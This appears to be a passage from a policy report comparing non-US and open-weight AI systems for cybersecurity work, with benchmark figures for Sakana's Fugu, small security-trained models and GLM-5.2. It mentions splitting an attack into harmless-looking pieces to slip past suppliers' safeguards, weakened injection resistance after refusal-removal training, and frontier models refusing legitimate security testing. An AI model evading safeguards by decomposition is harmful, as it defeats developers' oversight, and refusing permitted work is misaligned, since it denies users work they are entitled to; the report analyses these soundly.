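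Customers outside Japan can apply, but Sakana does not offer any Fugu model in the European Union or the rest of the European Economic Area. It says it is still working to comply with European data protection law and other EU rules. A Canadian bank worried about another US order could therefore apply for Fugu Cyber, but a German bank could not.

Sakana's review of applicants also matters to the companies that supply its models. A US developer that sells Sakana access to its models sees requests from Sakana, not from the final customer. If an orchestrator splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces, each supplier may see only one of them. But an orchestrator cannot make a supplier's model accept a request that its safeguards block, and the default GPT-5.5 refuses to write exploits. Fugu Cyber must therefore use models with looser safeguards, use open-weight models, or leave some security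 work undone, and Sakana has not explained which.

Sakana warns customers not to expect too much from any model. It says large organisations struggle to use Mythos without security specialists and close integration with their own code, and that models used alone produce false alarms. The argument is plausible, though Sakana has an interest in making it because it sells this kind of help. For many companies, losing access to the best model may do less harm than having nobody who can check what a model finds.

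### Whose models are in the pool

At the June launch, the pool included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sakana left out Fable 5 and Mythos Preview because it did not regard them as publicly accessible. The three included models clearly handled much of the workload, although Sakana described the pool as large. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Fugu Ultra divided the questions fairly evenly among them.

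Sakana treats its choice of models as proprietary and does not show customers which ones handled a request, so outsiders cannot be certain which models are in Fugu Cyber's pool. It probably used some of the same American models as the first two products, since it came out only a month after them.

By late 2026 Sakana was describing its flagship differently. It says on the product page that version 2.0 of Fugu Ultra "does not rely on individual proprietary frontier models" and draws on a pool of open and specialised models. This could mean that the pool contains no closed models, or only that Fugu Ultra could work without any particular one. The second reading seems more likely, because Sakana specifies that Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are not in the pool, which would hardly be necessary if it had removed every closed model. Sakana also says it generally needs about two weeks to train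 and evaluate updated Fugu models after a new frontier model comes out.

Another product, Fugu Max, uses many open-weight models, including Nvidia's Nemotron family. Nemotron is American too, but Sakana could keep running a downloaded copy whatever the US government decided. None of these statements is about Fugu Cyber, which is still at version 1.0.

### What happens if US suppliers withdraw

Sakana says that if one provider restricts access, Fugu "dynamically routes around the disruption". This is believable for a single provider, because the basic Fugu scores every available model and uses the scores to choose, so it can skip a model that is no longer available. Nielsen and colleagues also gave one version of the Conductor extra training with randomly chosen subsets of models, so that it could work with whichever models it had.

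This protection would leave a Fugu customer less exposed than SK Telecom was when Anthropic revoked its access to Mythos. But as AgentPedia points out, the customer depends on Sakana instead, including its policies and its relationships with the model developers.

The June order did not test any of this, because it covered only models that Fugu did not use. An order to all the leading US developers could have removed all three models Sakana named.

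Research by Nielsen and colleagues gives some idea of what would be left without closed models. When they restricted the retrained Conductor to open-weight models, it still beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%. But they had limited every model to short answers with little or no reasoning, and under those limits Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest average of the three closed models in the pool. They did not test any security tasks.

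TRINITY's results give Sakana's claim less support. Four of the seven models in its pool were open-weight, yet on a programming test the trained coordinator ended up using only the three closed American ones. With the limits on answer length removed, it scored 86.2%, only slightly above the 83.8% that GPT-5 scored alone. Fugu Ultra's gains in June were similarly modest. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, it scored 73.7%, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8.

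These experiments are from 2025, and open-weight models have improved a lot since then. NSFOCUS's system, which runs on a Chinese open-weight model, scored well above Fugu Cyber on CyberGym. Sakana could therefore probably build a competent system without any closed American model. It would depend on open-weight models from China and the United States, at least until it had strong models of its own, which it said in June it planned to add. Even the orchestrators in the two research papers started from Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

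### A foreign system is not always a foreign capability

Suppose the US government restricted exports of a cyber model, and the model's developer argued that South Korean customers could buy Fugu Cyber instead. Under the foreign availability test, BIS would ask how much Fugu Cyber relies on US technology. If it sends the hard parts of each task to GPT-5.5, the South Korean customers are buying American capability through a company in Tokyo. The US government could cut off that access with an order to OpenAI, without Japan's help. Fugu Cyber would then show that foreign customers can reach US models through an intermediary, which is an enforcement problem rather than evidence that they have an alternative to US models.

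The developer would have a better case if Fugu Cyber ran entirely on open-weight models. But most of its ability would then come from models that the Koreans could download themselves, and the developer would do better to cite those models directly. Sakana would contribute the few extra points from orchestration and the convenience of a finished service. These are worth paying for, but they are a small part of what an export control would be meant to protect.

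Sakana could settle much of the question by publishing Fugu Cyber's scores with every US-hosted model removed from the pool. It may now be better able to do so, because on 20 November Sakana AI (2026) announced a Security Research Group, separate from its commercial business, that is supposed to publish reproducible benchmarks.

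## Small security-trained models from Israel, the Gulf, Europe and Asia

Sakana AI's customers depend on the companies whose models it uses. Developers can avoid this dependence by downloading a small open-weight model, giving it extra security training and running it on their own computers. Several teams outside the United States have done so, mostly with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The training improved the models' security knowledge, but there is much less evidence that they can find or exploit new flaws, the ability that worried the US government in June.

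### Three ways to specialise a model

A language model learns by predicting text. In continued pretraining, a developer resumes that exercise with security writing, such as vulnerability records, manuals and blog posts. For each token x_t, the model uses the earlier tokens to assign a probability to every possible next one, and training adjusts its parameters to make this sum smaller:

loss = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)).

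A model that has processed thousands of reports about missing length checks, like the one in the 64-byte example, is more likely to name the weakness correctly and suggest the usual repair. It gains facts and vocabulary, but it can get worse at conversation. In *PRIMUS*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on another 2.76 billion tokens for the Japanese security company Trend Micro. Afterwards the model tended to continue a user's text instead of following instructions.

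Instruction training, which uses requests paired with good answers, repairs this. Trend Micro used only 835 conversations, then blended the new model's parameters with those of the original Llama to recover most of what was still lost.

The answers can also include worked reasoning. Yu and colleagues collected solutions from OpenAI's o1-preview and trained their model on the correct ones, which is a form of distillation. On questions from the CISSP, a professional security exam, the original Llama got 70.7% right when it had to answer immediately and 72.9% when it could reason first. Training on security text and conversations raised this to 76.0%, and adding o1-preview's reasoning raised it to 77.8%. The paper's reported gain of 10% is the rise from 70.7% to 77.8%, so the copied reasoning accounts for only about a quarter of it.

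In reinforcement learning, the model gets a score instead of an answer to copy. A common method called GRPO has the model try each task several times and compares each attempt's score r_i with the others:

advantage_i = (r_i − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. The method needs tasks that a program can mark reliably. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of such tasks, built from 1,642 tools for Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers. The model receives a request in English and must write the exact command.

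Suppose the request is to check port 445 on every machine in a small network, and the right command is `nmap -p 445 10.0.0.0/24`. A model that writes `nmap --ports 445 10.0.0.0/24` has the right tool and target but uses an option that doesn't exist. It gets 1 for the tool, 0 for the option and 1 for the target, an average of 0.67. These partial marks let training favour a nearly correct command over a useless one without running either.

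Pentest-R1, an experiment that Mayoral-Vilches reviews, suggests how the methods combine. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved 3.0% of the tasks on AutoPenBench, a test of breaking into systems. Training it to imitate about 14,000 steps by human experts left the score at 3.0%, while reinforcement learning on the same steps raised it to 9.1%. Using imitation first, then that reinforcement learning, then practice on live challenges raised it to 24.2%. Mayoral-Vilches credits imitation with the last 15 points, but it is unclear how much imitation added because, by the review's description, the 9.1% version also lacked the live practice.

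### How RedSage's developers trained it

Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi developed RedSage with the universities of Bonn and Milan. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) describe its training in unusual detail in *RedSage*. They started with Qwen3-8B-Base, a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model without chat training.

They first ran a small classifier over FineWeb, a public collection of about 15 trillion tokens from the web, to find security text. It picked out roughly 125 million documents. They mixed in general educational text so that the model would not forget other subjects, removed near-duplicates and divided what remained into 20 parts by date. To save money, they used only five parts, about 11.7 billion tokens.

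They then added 28,637 hand-picked documents from trusted sources. These included catalogues of attack techniques, accounts of successful break-ins by security testers, and manuals for command-line tools. This collection was only about 0.15 billion tokens, but in separate experiments it raised the average score on standard security tests by 3.64 points, compared with 1.85 for the web text.

For the next stage, one AI agent read each chosen document and listed the skills it could teach. A second agent turned these skills into about 266,000 conversations between a user and a security expert. The researchers combined the conversations with general instructions. Finally, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The answer pairs were not about security, and this step slightly lowered the security scores.

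Before that last step, RedSage averaged 81.3% on the standard tests, 5.59 points above Alibaba's chat version of Qwen3-8B. The lead was only 3.75 points when the researchers compared the two models before either had chat training, so some of the larger lead may reflect weaknesses in Alibaba's chat version. RedSage also did well on a quiz its developers wrote, but they drew the questions from the same 28,637 documents they had used for training.

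Li and colleagues, some of whom also built RedSage, later added the third method. They trained RedSage on 3,504 requests from *KaliBench* and tested it on 5,000 others. Before this training, RedSage wrote 19.7% of the commands exactly right without hints. Imitation raised this to 30.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 32.2%. When the model could consult the tools' manuals, imitation raised its score from 67.2% to 77.1%, but reinforcement learning then lowered it to 69.4%.

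### MiST, CyberPal 2.0 and the alias family

The Israeli company Dream also chose its training text carefully, but went further by rewriting it. For *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) collected vulnerability records, catalogues of weaknesses, detection rules and official guidance. They had another Qwen model rewrite most of these documents in several ways: as a paraphrase, a textbook chapter, a set of short questions and answers, or an explanation of why a flaw deserved its severity score. The same model then marked the results out of ten, and the researchers discarded anything below eight. They concede that a model may miss mistakes in its own writing.

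To test the idea, they trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B on about 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary security text, roughly twice as much as MiST had. This copy did worse than MiST on nearly every test. The 8-billion-parameter MiST averaged 61.7% across 13 measures, 13.1 points above Qwen3-8B's 48.6%. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 8.6 points and reached 63.2%. More than a quarter of the smaller model's gain came from a single task, naming the attack techniques that a passage describes, where its score rose from 9.4% to 57.3%. That skill is useful to an analyst, but much of the improvement may be learning a catalogue's labels.

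CyberPal 2.0 is a borderline case because its developer, IBM, is American. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) lists the team's affiliation only as IBM Research, which has laboratories in the United States, Israel and several other countries. Even if the team worked outside the United States, the model belongs to a US company, so it would be a poor example of a non-US source. However, IBM has published the 20-billion-parameter version, so anyone abroad can download it.

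Levi and colleagues focused on worked reasoning. Security experts set out the steps a good answer should follow for each of 105 kinds of task. An open-weight OpenAI model then searched the web for evidence and rewrote short answers to follow those steps. The resulting models gained 7–14% on average. The largest beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 at matching vulnerabilities to their underlying weaknesses, though both are now old.

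Alias Robotics in Spain is the only one of these developers to publish results mainly from hands-on tasks. It uses Cybench, a set of puzzles in which the model must break a cipher or get into a program to find a hidden piece of text. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 33 of these puzzles, with up to three attempts at each. The company's alias0, from May 2025, solved 6, alias1 solved 14 in October, and alias2 solved 25 in January 2026. The smaller alias2-mini solved 16. Alias Robotics does not say in the paper which base model it used or how large its own models are.

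The number of attempts matters in these comparisons. With three attempts, alias1 solved two fewer puzzles than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports a wider gap with one attempt on a slightly larger set, where alias1 solved 31% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46%.

The software around the model also affects the results. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) reports that alias2-mini solved from 7 to 15 puzzles, depending on which of five agent programs ran it. That difference is as large as the one between alias0 and alias1. When four of the programs worked in parallel and shared their findings, they solved 19.

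| Model and developer | Size and base model | Security training data | Reported result | Average in Dream's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage (Khalifa University, UAE, with Bonn and Milan) | 8 billion; Qwen3 | About 11.8 billion tokens; 266,000 conversations | Up 5.59 points on standard security tests | 56.5% |
| MiST (Dream, Israel) | 8 billion; Qwen3 | About 1.2 billion tokens, mostly rewritten text, plus conversations | Up 13.1 points on 13 measures | 61.7% |
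| MiST (Dream, Israel) | 32 billion; Qwen3 | The same method | Up 8.6 points on 13 measures | 63.2% |
| Primus (Trend Micro, Japan) | 8 billion; Llama 3.1 | 2.76 billion tokens; 835 conversations | Up 15.88% in a combined score | 50.6% |
| CyberPal 2.0 (IBM, US-owned) | 4, 8 and 14 billion; Qwen3. 20 billion; OpenAI's gpt-oss | Worked answers based on a set of 403,000 instructions | Up 7–14% on average | 58.5% (20 billion) |
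| alias2 (Alias Robotics, Spain) | Not given | Not given | 25 of 33 Cybench puzzles, against 6 for alias0 | Not tested |

The results reported in different rows are not comparable. Primus's 15.88%, for example, is the relative increase in a sum of seven test results, one of which is an error score that is subtracted. About half of the increase came from smaller errors in predicting how severe a flaw is. On CyberMetric, the security quiz, Primus improved by only one percentage point.

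The last column is more useful because Ovadia and colleagues gave all these models the same tests. But Dream chose the tests. It also turned off reasoning modes where it could, which may have lowered the scores of models that depend on reasoning.

### What knowledge tests miss

One task in CTI-Bench, which most of these developers use, is to read a published description of a vulnerability and classify the vulnerability as one of more than 900 kinds of weakness. A model looking for a new flaw has no such description. It has to read a large program, identify a line that might be flawed and produce an input that confirms the flaw.

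Dream's results include a task that comes a little closer to this. PrimeVul pairs a flawed piece of code with its repaired version, and a model succeeds only if it judges both correctly. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the pairs right. RedSage scored 1.6%, or 14.8% when it reasoned step by step, and no model in the comparison scored above 18%. Scores this far below chance mean that the models usually gave both versions the same verdict. They could probably recognise the kind of code that often has flaws, but could rarely tell whether the flaw was there.

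RedSage's results on Kali Linux show a similar gap between knowledge and practice. It correctly answered about 80% of multiple-choice questions on the Kali tools, each with four possible answers. In *KaliBench*, where even a misspelled command-line option counts as an error, it wrote only about 20% of the commands exactly right.

Cybench demands more, since the model has to act and recover from mistakes, but somebody designed each puzzle to have a solution. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that success falls by a factor of 3.5 to 6 when models move from such puzzles to vulnerabilities in real software. So even alias2's 25 puzzles are weak evidence that it could do well on *ExploitGym*, where Mythos Preview had its clearest lead.

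Ovadia and colleagues describe MiST's results as evidence of better knowledge and structured analysis, and say they did not thoroughly test tool use or long tasks. No result in the table would much help a company that wanted BIS to lift a control on an exploit-writing model.

### Whose technology is underneath

Every model in the table with a known base started from Chinese or American weights. RedSage, MiST and three of the four CyberPal models use Qwen. Primus uses Llama, and the largest CyberPal uses OpenAI's gpt-oss. Trend Micro also used GPT-4o to write the answers in its conversations and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to evaluate them, while Dream used Qwen for both tasks.

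A supplier cannot cut off a developer that already has the model's weights, as it could with Sakana, which relies on hosted models. It can only refuse to publish its next model, and the developer can then switch suppliers, since both American and Chinese companies publish good models.

These developers also use American chips. Khalifa University's team trained RedSage on 32 Nvidia A100s, and the EU's supercomputing programme gave the team time on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. Trend Micro used 32 newer H200s for continued pretraining, and Dream ran all its experiments on one machine with eight B200s. These chip counts are far below the threshold in the November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, so limits on large data centres would hardly slow this kind of work.

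### Are specialised models worth having?

Privacy is usually the first argument for a specialised model. Security staff handle passwords, server names and details of unpatched flaws, and Mayoral-Vilches reports that users of the CAI agent framework routinely paste such material into prompts. Some work also happens on networks with no outside connection. Alias Robotics says European state bodies and police forces use its alias2-mini model, which runs entirely on the customer's premises.

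Privacy is a good reason to run a model locally, but it is not in itself a reason to specialise one, because a bank can also run an ordinary Qwen model on its own machines. The specialised model has to give better answers on the same hardware, or equally good answers on less hardware.

Small, specially trained models can rival frontier models on some narrow jobs. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a specially trained Qwen model beat frontier models by 15 to 20 points at sorting documents into 51 fixed subcategories. Much of the advantage came from keeping to the list, whereas GPT-5 sometimes invented categories. The small model trained to gain higher privileges on Linux machines came close to Claude Opus 4.6. In both cases the task stays the same and the developer can check the answers, so repeated practice improves the model.

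The evidence on cost is mixed. Dahiya and colleagues, who work for a company that develops security models, compared their model with frontier models at judging whether code was vulnerable. Their model used an average of 218 tokens per decision, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 3,961. It also wrongly flagged 9.7% of the safe code, compared with 15% to 46% for most of the frontier models, which would save reviewers a lot of time.

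But alias2-mini is not cheap by the company's own figures. The company charges $5 per million tokens, not far below the price of about $5.94 it gives elsewhere for the most advanced general models. One full run of the 33 puzzles cost between $727 and $5,122, depending on the agent program. A customer with its own hardware might pay less.

Refusals are a stronger argument for security-trained models. GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security testing in two or three of every five runs, according to Dahiya and colleagues. In *KaliBench*, Claude Opus 5 answered only 73.5% of the requests, and Li and colleagues suspect that safety restrictions were the reason. But GPT-5.6-Sol answered nearly all of them, so refusals depend on the provider's policy and not just on whether a model is general. Even with missing answers counted as wrong, Opus 5 wrote 44.0% of the commands exactly right, compared with 32.2%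 for the specially trained RedSage.

Training a model not to refuse requests may also weaken its other protections. Mayoral-Vilches cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 55,000 synthetic security examples. Its score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input fell from 0.95 to 0.15. This weakness matters in a security tool because the malware and phishing emails it has to read could contain such instructions.

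The main argument against specialising is that general models improve too quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 86.3% on RedSage's standard tests, five points above RedSage. Qwen3-32B, a larger general model from the same family as RedSage's base, was one point ahead. On Cybench, alias2 solved two fewer puzzles than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, but one more than the newer Claude Opus 4.6, so a specialist can stay close for a while. In *KaliBench*, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 61.7% of the commands exactly right, nearly twice as many as the best version of RedSage.

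MiST is the best counterexample. Its 32-billion-parameter version beat GPT-5.4-mini by two points in Dream's tests, but GPT-5.4-mini is smaller and cheaper than OpenAI's best model, and Dream had turned off its reasoning. Specialisation also helped the larger MiST less than the smaller one, leaving the larger only 1.5 points ahead. That would make sense if bigger general models already contain much of the knowledge that the extra training adds, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

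*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Lin and colleagues in which specialised models were not consistently better than general ones at detecting vulnerabilities. Users don't seem to find them consistently better either. Alias Robotics offers its own models as defaults in its CAI framework, yet they handled only 17% of the calls that Mayoral-Vilches counted, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models together handled 41%.

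Dahiya and colleagues asked frontier models to attack five web applications containing 118 known flaws. On their own, the models found 4–8% of the flaws, and with professional tools they found 10–19%. Detection rates rose above 50% when the researchers put a model inside agent software that followed a human tester's procedure for each kind of flaw. The researchers argue for specialised models, but the software worked with Claude and Gemini as well as with the company's own model, so much of the improvement came from the procedure.

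Access to the manuals in *KaliBench* had a similar effect, raising the share of exactly correct commands across the open-weight models from 22.3% to 73.1%. With manuals and time to reason, the ordinary Qwen3-8B reached 80.9%, better than any version of RedSage. A user who can give a general model the right documents may not need to train a model for security.

A foreign company that lost access to Mythos could still use one of these small models to sort alerts, look up weaknesses or draft commands, but it would have much less reason to expect one to write exploits for unfamiliar flaws. The training methods are public, though, so a developer could apply them to a much larger base model. The choice of base model seems to matter more than the extra security training. GLM-5.2, a general Chinese open-weight model with about 90 times as many parameters as RedSage, wrote 41.3% of the *KaliBench*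 commands exactly right without manuals or any training on that benchmark.

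## The Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are general models built for programming, mathematics, long reasoning and conversation, but they belong in this comparison because they rival many security-focused systems at security work. Both came out in China in the spring of 2026, and anyone can download them. In July AISI, the British testing body, found that they performed about as well as closed American models released four to seven months earlier.

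### Who made them and what it takes to run them

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, a name many people still use. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body. Z.ai gave its paying subscribers GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and published the weights on 16 June. It reported no security test results of its own. NVIDIA (2026) lists software engineering, mathematics and general conversation among the model's uses, but not security.

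DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released a preview of V4-Pro on 24 April (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). The finished version followed on 13 August, after AISI had tested the preview.

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, which processes each token with only a small share of the parameters, about 40 billion in GLM-5.2 and 49 billion in V4-Pro. They therefore need little computation for their size, although the whole model still has to fit in memory. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that stores each parameter in one byte and takes up roughly 750 gigabytes. That is too large for an ordinary laptop, but it fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which a company or a well-funded criminal group can rent by the hour.

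Both developers chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the models.

### AISI's tests

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. The narrow tasks each require one skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, breaking a cipher, attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI used 70 of them at four levels of difficulty:

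| Level | Tasks | Who could typically solve them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst |
| Apprentice | 25 | Someone with 1–3 years in security |
| Practitioner | 19 | Someone with 3–10 years in security |
| Expert | 8 | Someone with more than 10 years in security |

Each model made five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 had about the same average success rate as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of February 2026, and this held at all four levels. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

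AISI chose the 70 tasks from a set of 96 so that it could compare the new models with older ones. When it used the full set and allowed 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones, so the result doesn't depend much on the token limit.

AISI also ran each model ten times on its 32-step range "The Last Ones", a network of about 20 machines in four sections. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, but then stalled and got about as far overall as Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 model that was not among the best at security even then. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the strongest closed models of the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, nearly finished the range.

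AISI cannot tell from these runs whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security testing company Irregular, suggests that planning is the larger problem for GLM-5.2. The model solved hard single tasks that required it to debug programs at a low level and change its approach after a failure. But it completed none of the company's multi-stage attacks, though it often managed the reconnaissance or an early break-in. Irregular placed its overall performance in a similar range to that of Opus 4.6 but found it less reliable.

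### How AISI turns scores into months

AISI gives both models the same tests, finds the earliest leading closed model that did about as well as the open-weight one, and counts the months between their releases:

capability gap = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the matching closed model.

| Open-weight model | Test | Matching closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
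| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months comes from GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. The figure excludes V4-Pro's result on the range, which would raise the upper end. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

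AISI's internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range overlaps slightly with that one, but on the narrow tasks alone the new gaps are 4 and 5 months, shorter than any AISI measured for the earlier models. This is reasonable evidence that the gap narrowed, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

The measured gap can also change abruptly, because the matching model must be one that a company has released. If GLM-5.2 had solved a few fewer tasks, its nearest match might have been a model from late 2025, and the gap would have grown by two or three months. It is safer to read "4 months" as "a few months" than as a precise measurement.

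A gap in months is also a poor measure of how far open-weight models trail the best model available today. GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.6 four months after Opus 4.6 was released, but in between, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had appeared and shown some of the largest jumps in ability that AISI had seen. If the gap of 4 to 7 months held for Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned that its results do not predict this. It planned to test Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 next, which CAISI later found to be better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits.

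CAISI used a different method and reached nearly the same answer for GLM-5.2. It fitted a statistical model in which each AI model i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance of success is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points stronger would therefore solve the same task about 91% of the time. This method can combine several benchmarks and compare models that were not all tested on the same ones.

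By this measure, GLM-5.2's security ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, in December 2025. So GLM-5.2 was somewhat nearer the frontier in security than in overall ability, even though Z.ai did not advertise it as a security model.

### What the tests cost

The open-weight models were much cheaper than the closed models they matched, at the prices their developers advertise:

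| What AISI paid for | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 million tokens on the range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

These are estimates, because AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, whose prices may differ. Someone who runs a model on their own machines would pay for hardware and electricity instead.

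V4-Pro's low price matters most for short tasks. A user could run V4-Pro about 45 times, on one target or on 45, for the cost of solving one short task with Opus 4.5. The low price helps much less with a long attack. Seventy runs of V4-Pro on "The Last Ones" would cost about as much as one run of Opus 4.6, but if V4-Pro lacks a skill that the attack needs, most of those runs will probably stop at the same point.

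### The claim that GLM-5.2 had caught up with Mythos

A few weeks before AISI published, Mallett (2026) made a much more dramatic claim in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, writing that China had "finally caught up" with Mythos on cybersecurity. The claim was based on a more careful Wall Street Journal article. According to the summary in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), researchers thought GLM-5.2 was on par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios but still behind the US companies in other areas. They also found that Claude Opus 4.8 could match Mythos at finding bugs if users gave it additional prompting, so GLM-5.2 was not the only other model that could do so.

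Much of the excitement came from *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) by Semgrep, a company that sells tools for checking code. Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw called an insecure direct object reference. For example, a customer opens an invoice at a web address ending in 1041, changes the number to 1042 and sees somebody else's invoice, because the program looks it up without checking who is asking. Such flaws are hard to find automatically because the code is missing a check rather than containing a dangerous instruction.

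Semgrep scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a program contains 40 flaws and a model reports 10, 8 of them real, the model has a precision of 80%, a recall of 20% and an F1 of 32%. GLM-5.2 had an F1 of 39% and cost only about $0.17 per flaw found. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models, while GPT-5.5 scored 20%. DeepSeek V4 scored 17%, the lowest of the ten configurations.

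Despite the title, the test did not include Mythos. Semgrep cautioned that it had used one task, one dataset and one run. Semgrep's own product lists the places in a program where outsiders can send requests, then directs the model to them. With GPT-5.5, it scored 61%, compared with 20% for the same model in OpenAI's coding agent.

Semgrep did include Mythos two months later, in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). Mythos had a precision of 80.0% and a recall of 13.9%, and GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead on both, with 82.6% and 16.0%. That lead may not exist. By Semgrep's count, Mythos found 20 of 144 real flaws. A recall of 16.0% would mean GLM-5.2 found 23, but its precision and its cost per flaw both suggest about 19, so Semgrep may have calculated the two recall figures from different totals.

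The test conditions also differed. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, while GLM-5.2 had instructions to look for this one. Semgrep also used a different method to mark Mythos's answers. The surrounding software strongly affected results, with GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varying by a factor of 6.5 across three set-ups. Still, the result suggests that Mythos in a finished product may do no better than a free model on a particular routine job.

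None of this contradicts AISI. Semgrep's test ends once the model has pointed to a missing check, which a person can exploit by changing a number in a web address. Flaws in browsers and operating systems take much more work to exploit, and Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in that work. CAISI's scores show how large the lead was over GLM-5.2:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | V4-Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
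|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | Not tested | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 32% (estimate) | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CTF-Archive consists of difficult hacking puzzles. ExploitBench, a different test from *ExploitGym*, uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model gets the faulty version and the patch, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for each of up to 16 achievements, from reproducing a crash to running code of its choice. GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third as much as Mythos Preview. It also scored well below Opus 4.8, though it had beaten Opus 4.8 at finding missing checks.

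So GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at spotting one type of flaw in ordinary web code but be about four months behind the frontier at mixed short tasks and nearly seven months behind at carrying out a whole attack. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) drew roughly this conclusion in June, writing that the tests supported a narrow claim about assisted security analysis.

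In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry, who also rated GLM-5.2 highly, suggested that Z.ai might have distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond, and nobody has publicly shown that this happened. If it did, part of GLM-5.2's skill came from American models, and better protection against distillation might slow its successors. Such protection would not affect GLM-5.2 itself, because its users already have the weights.

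### Which safeguards survive publication

The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious accounts, filter requests as Anthropic does for Fable 5, ban users and fix a safeguard after someone bypasses it. Z.ai and DeepSeek can do the same for people who use their hosted services, but none of these measures apply to downloaded copies of their models.

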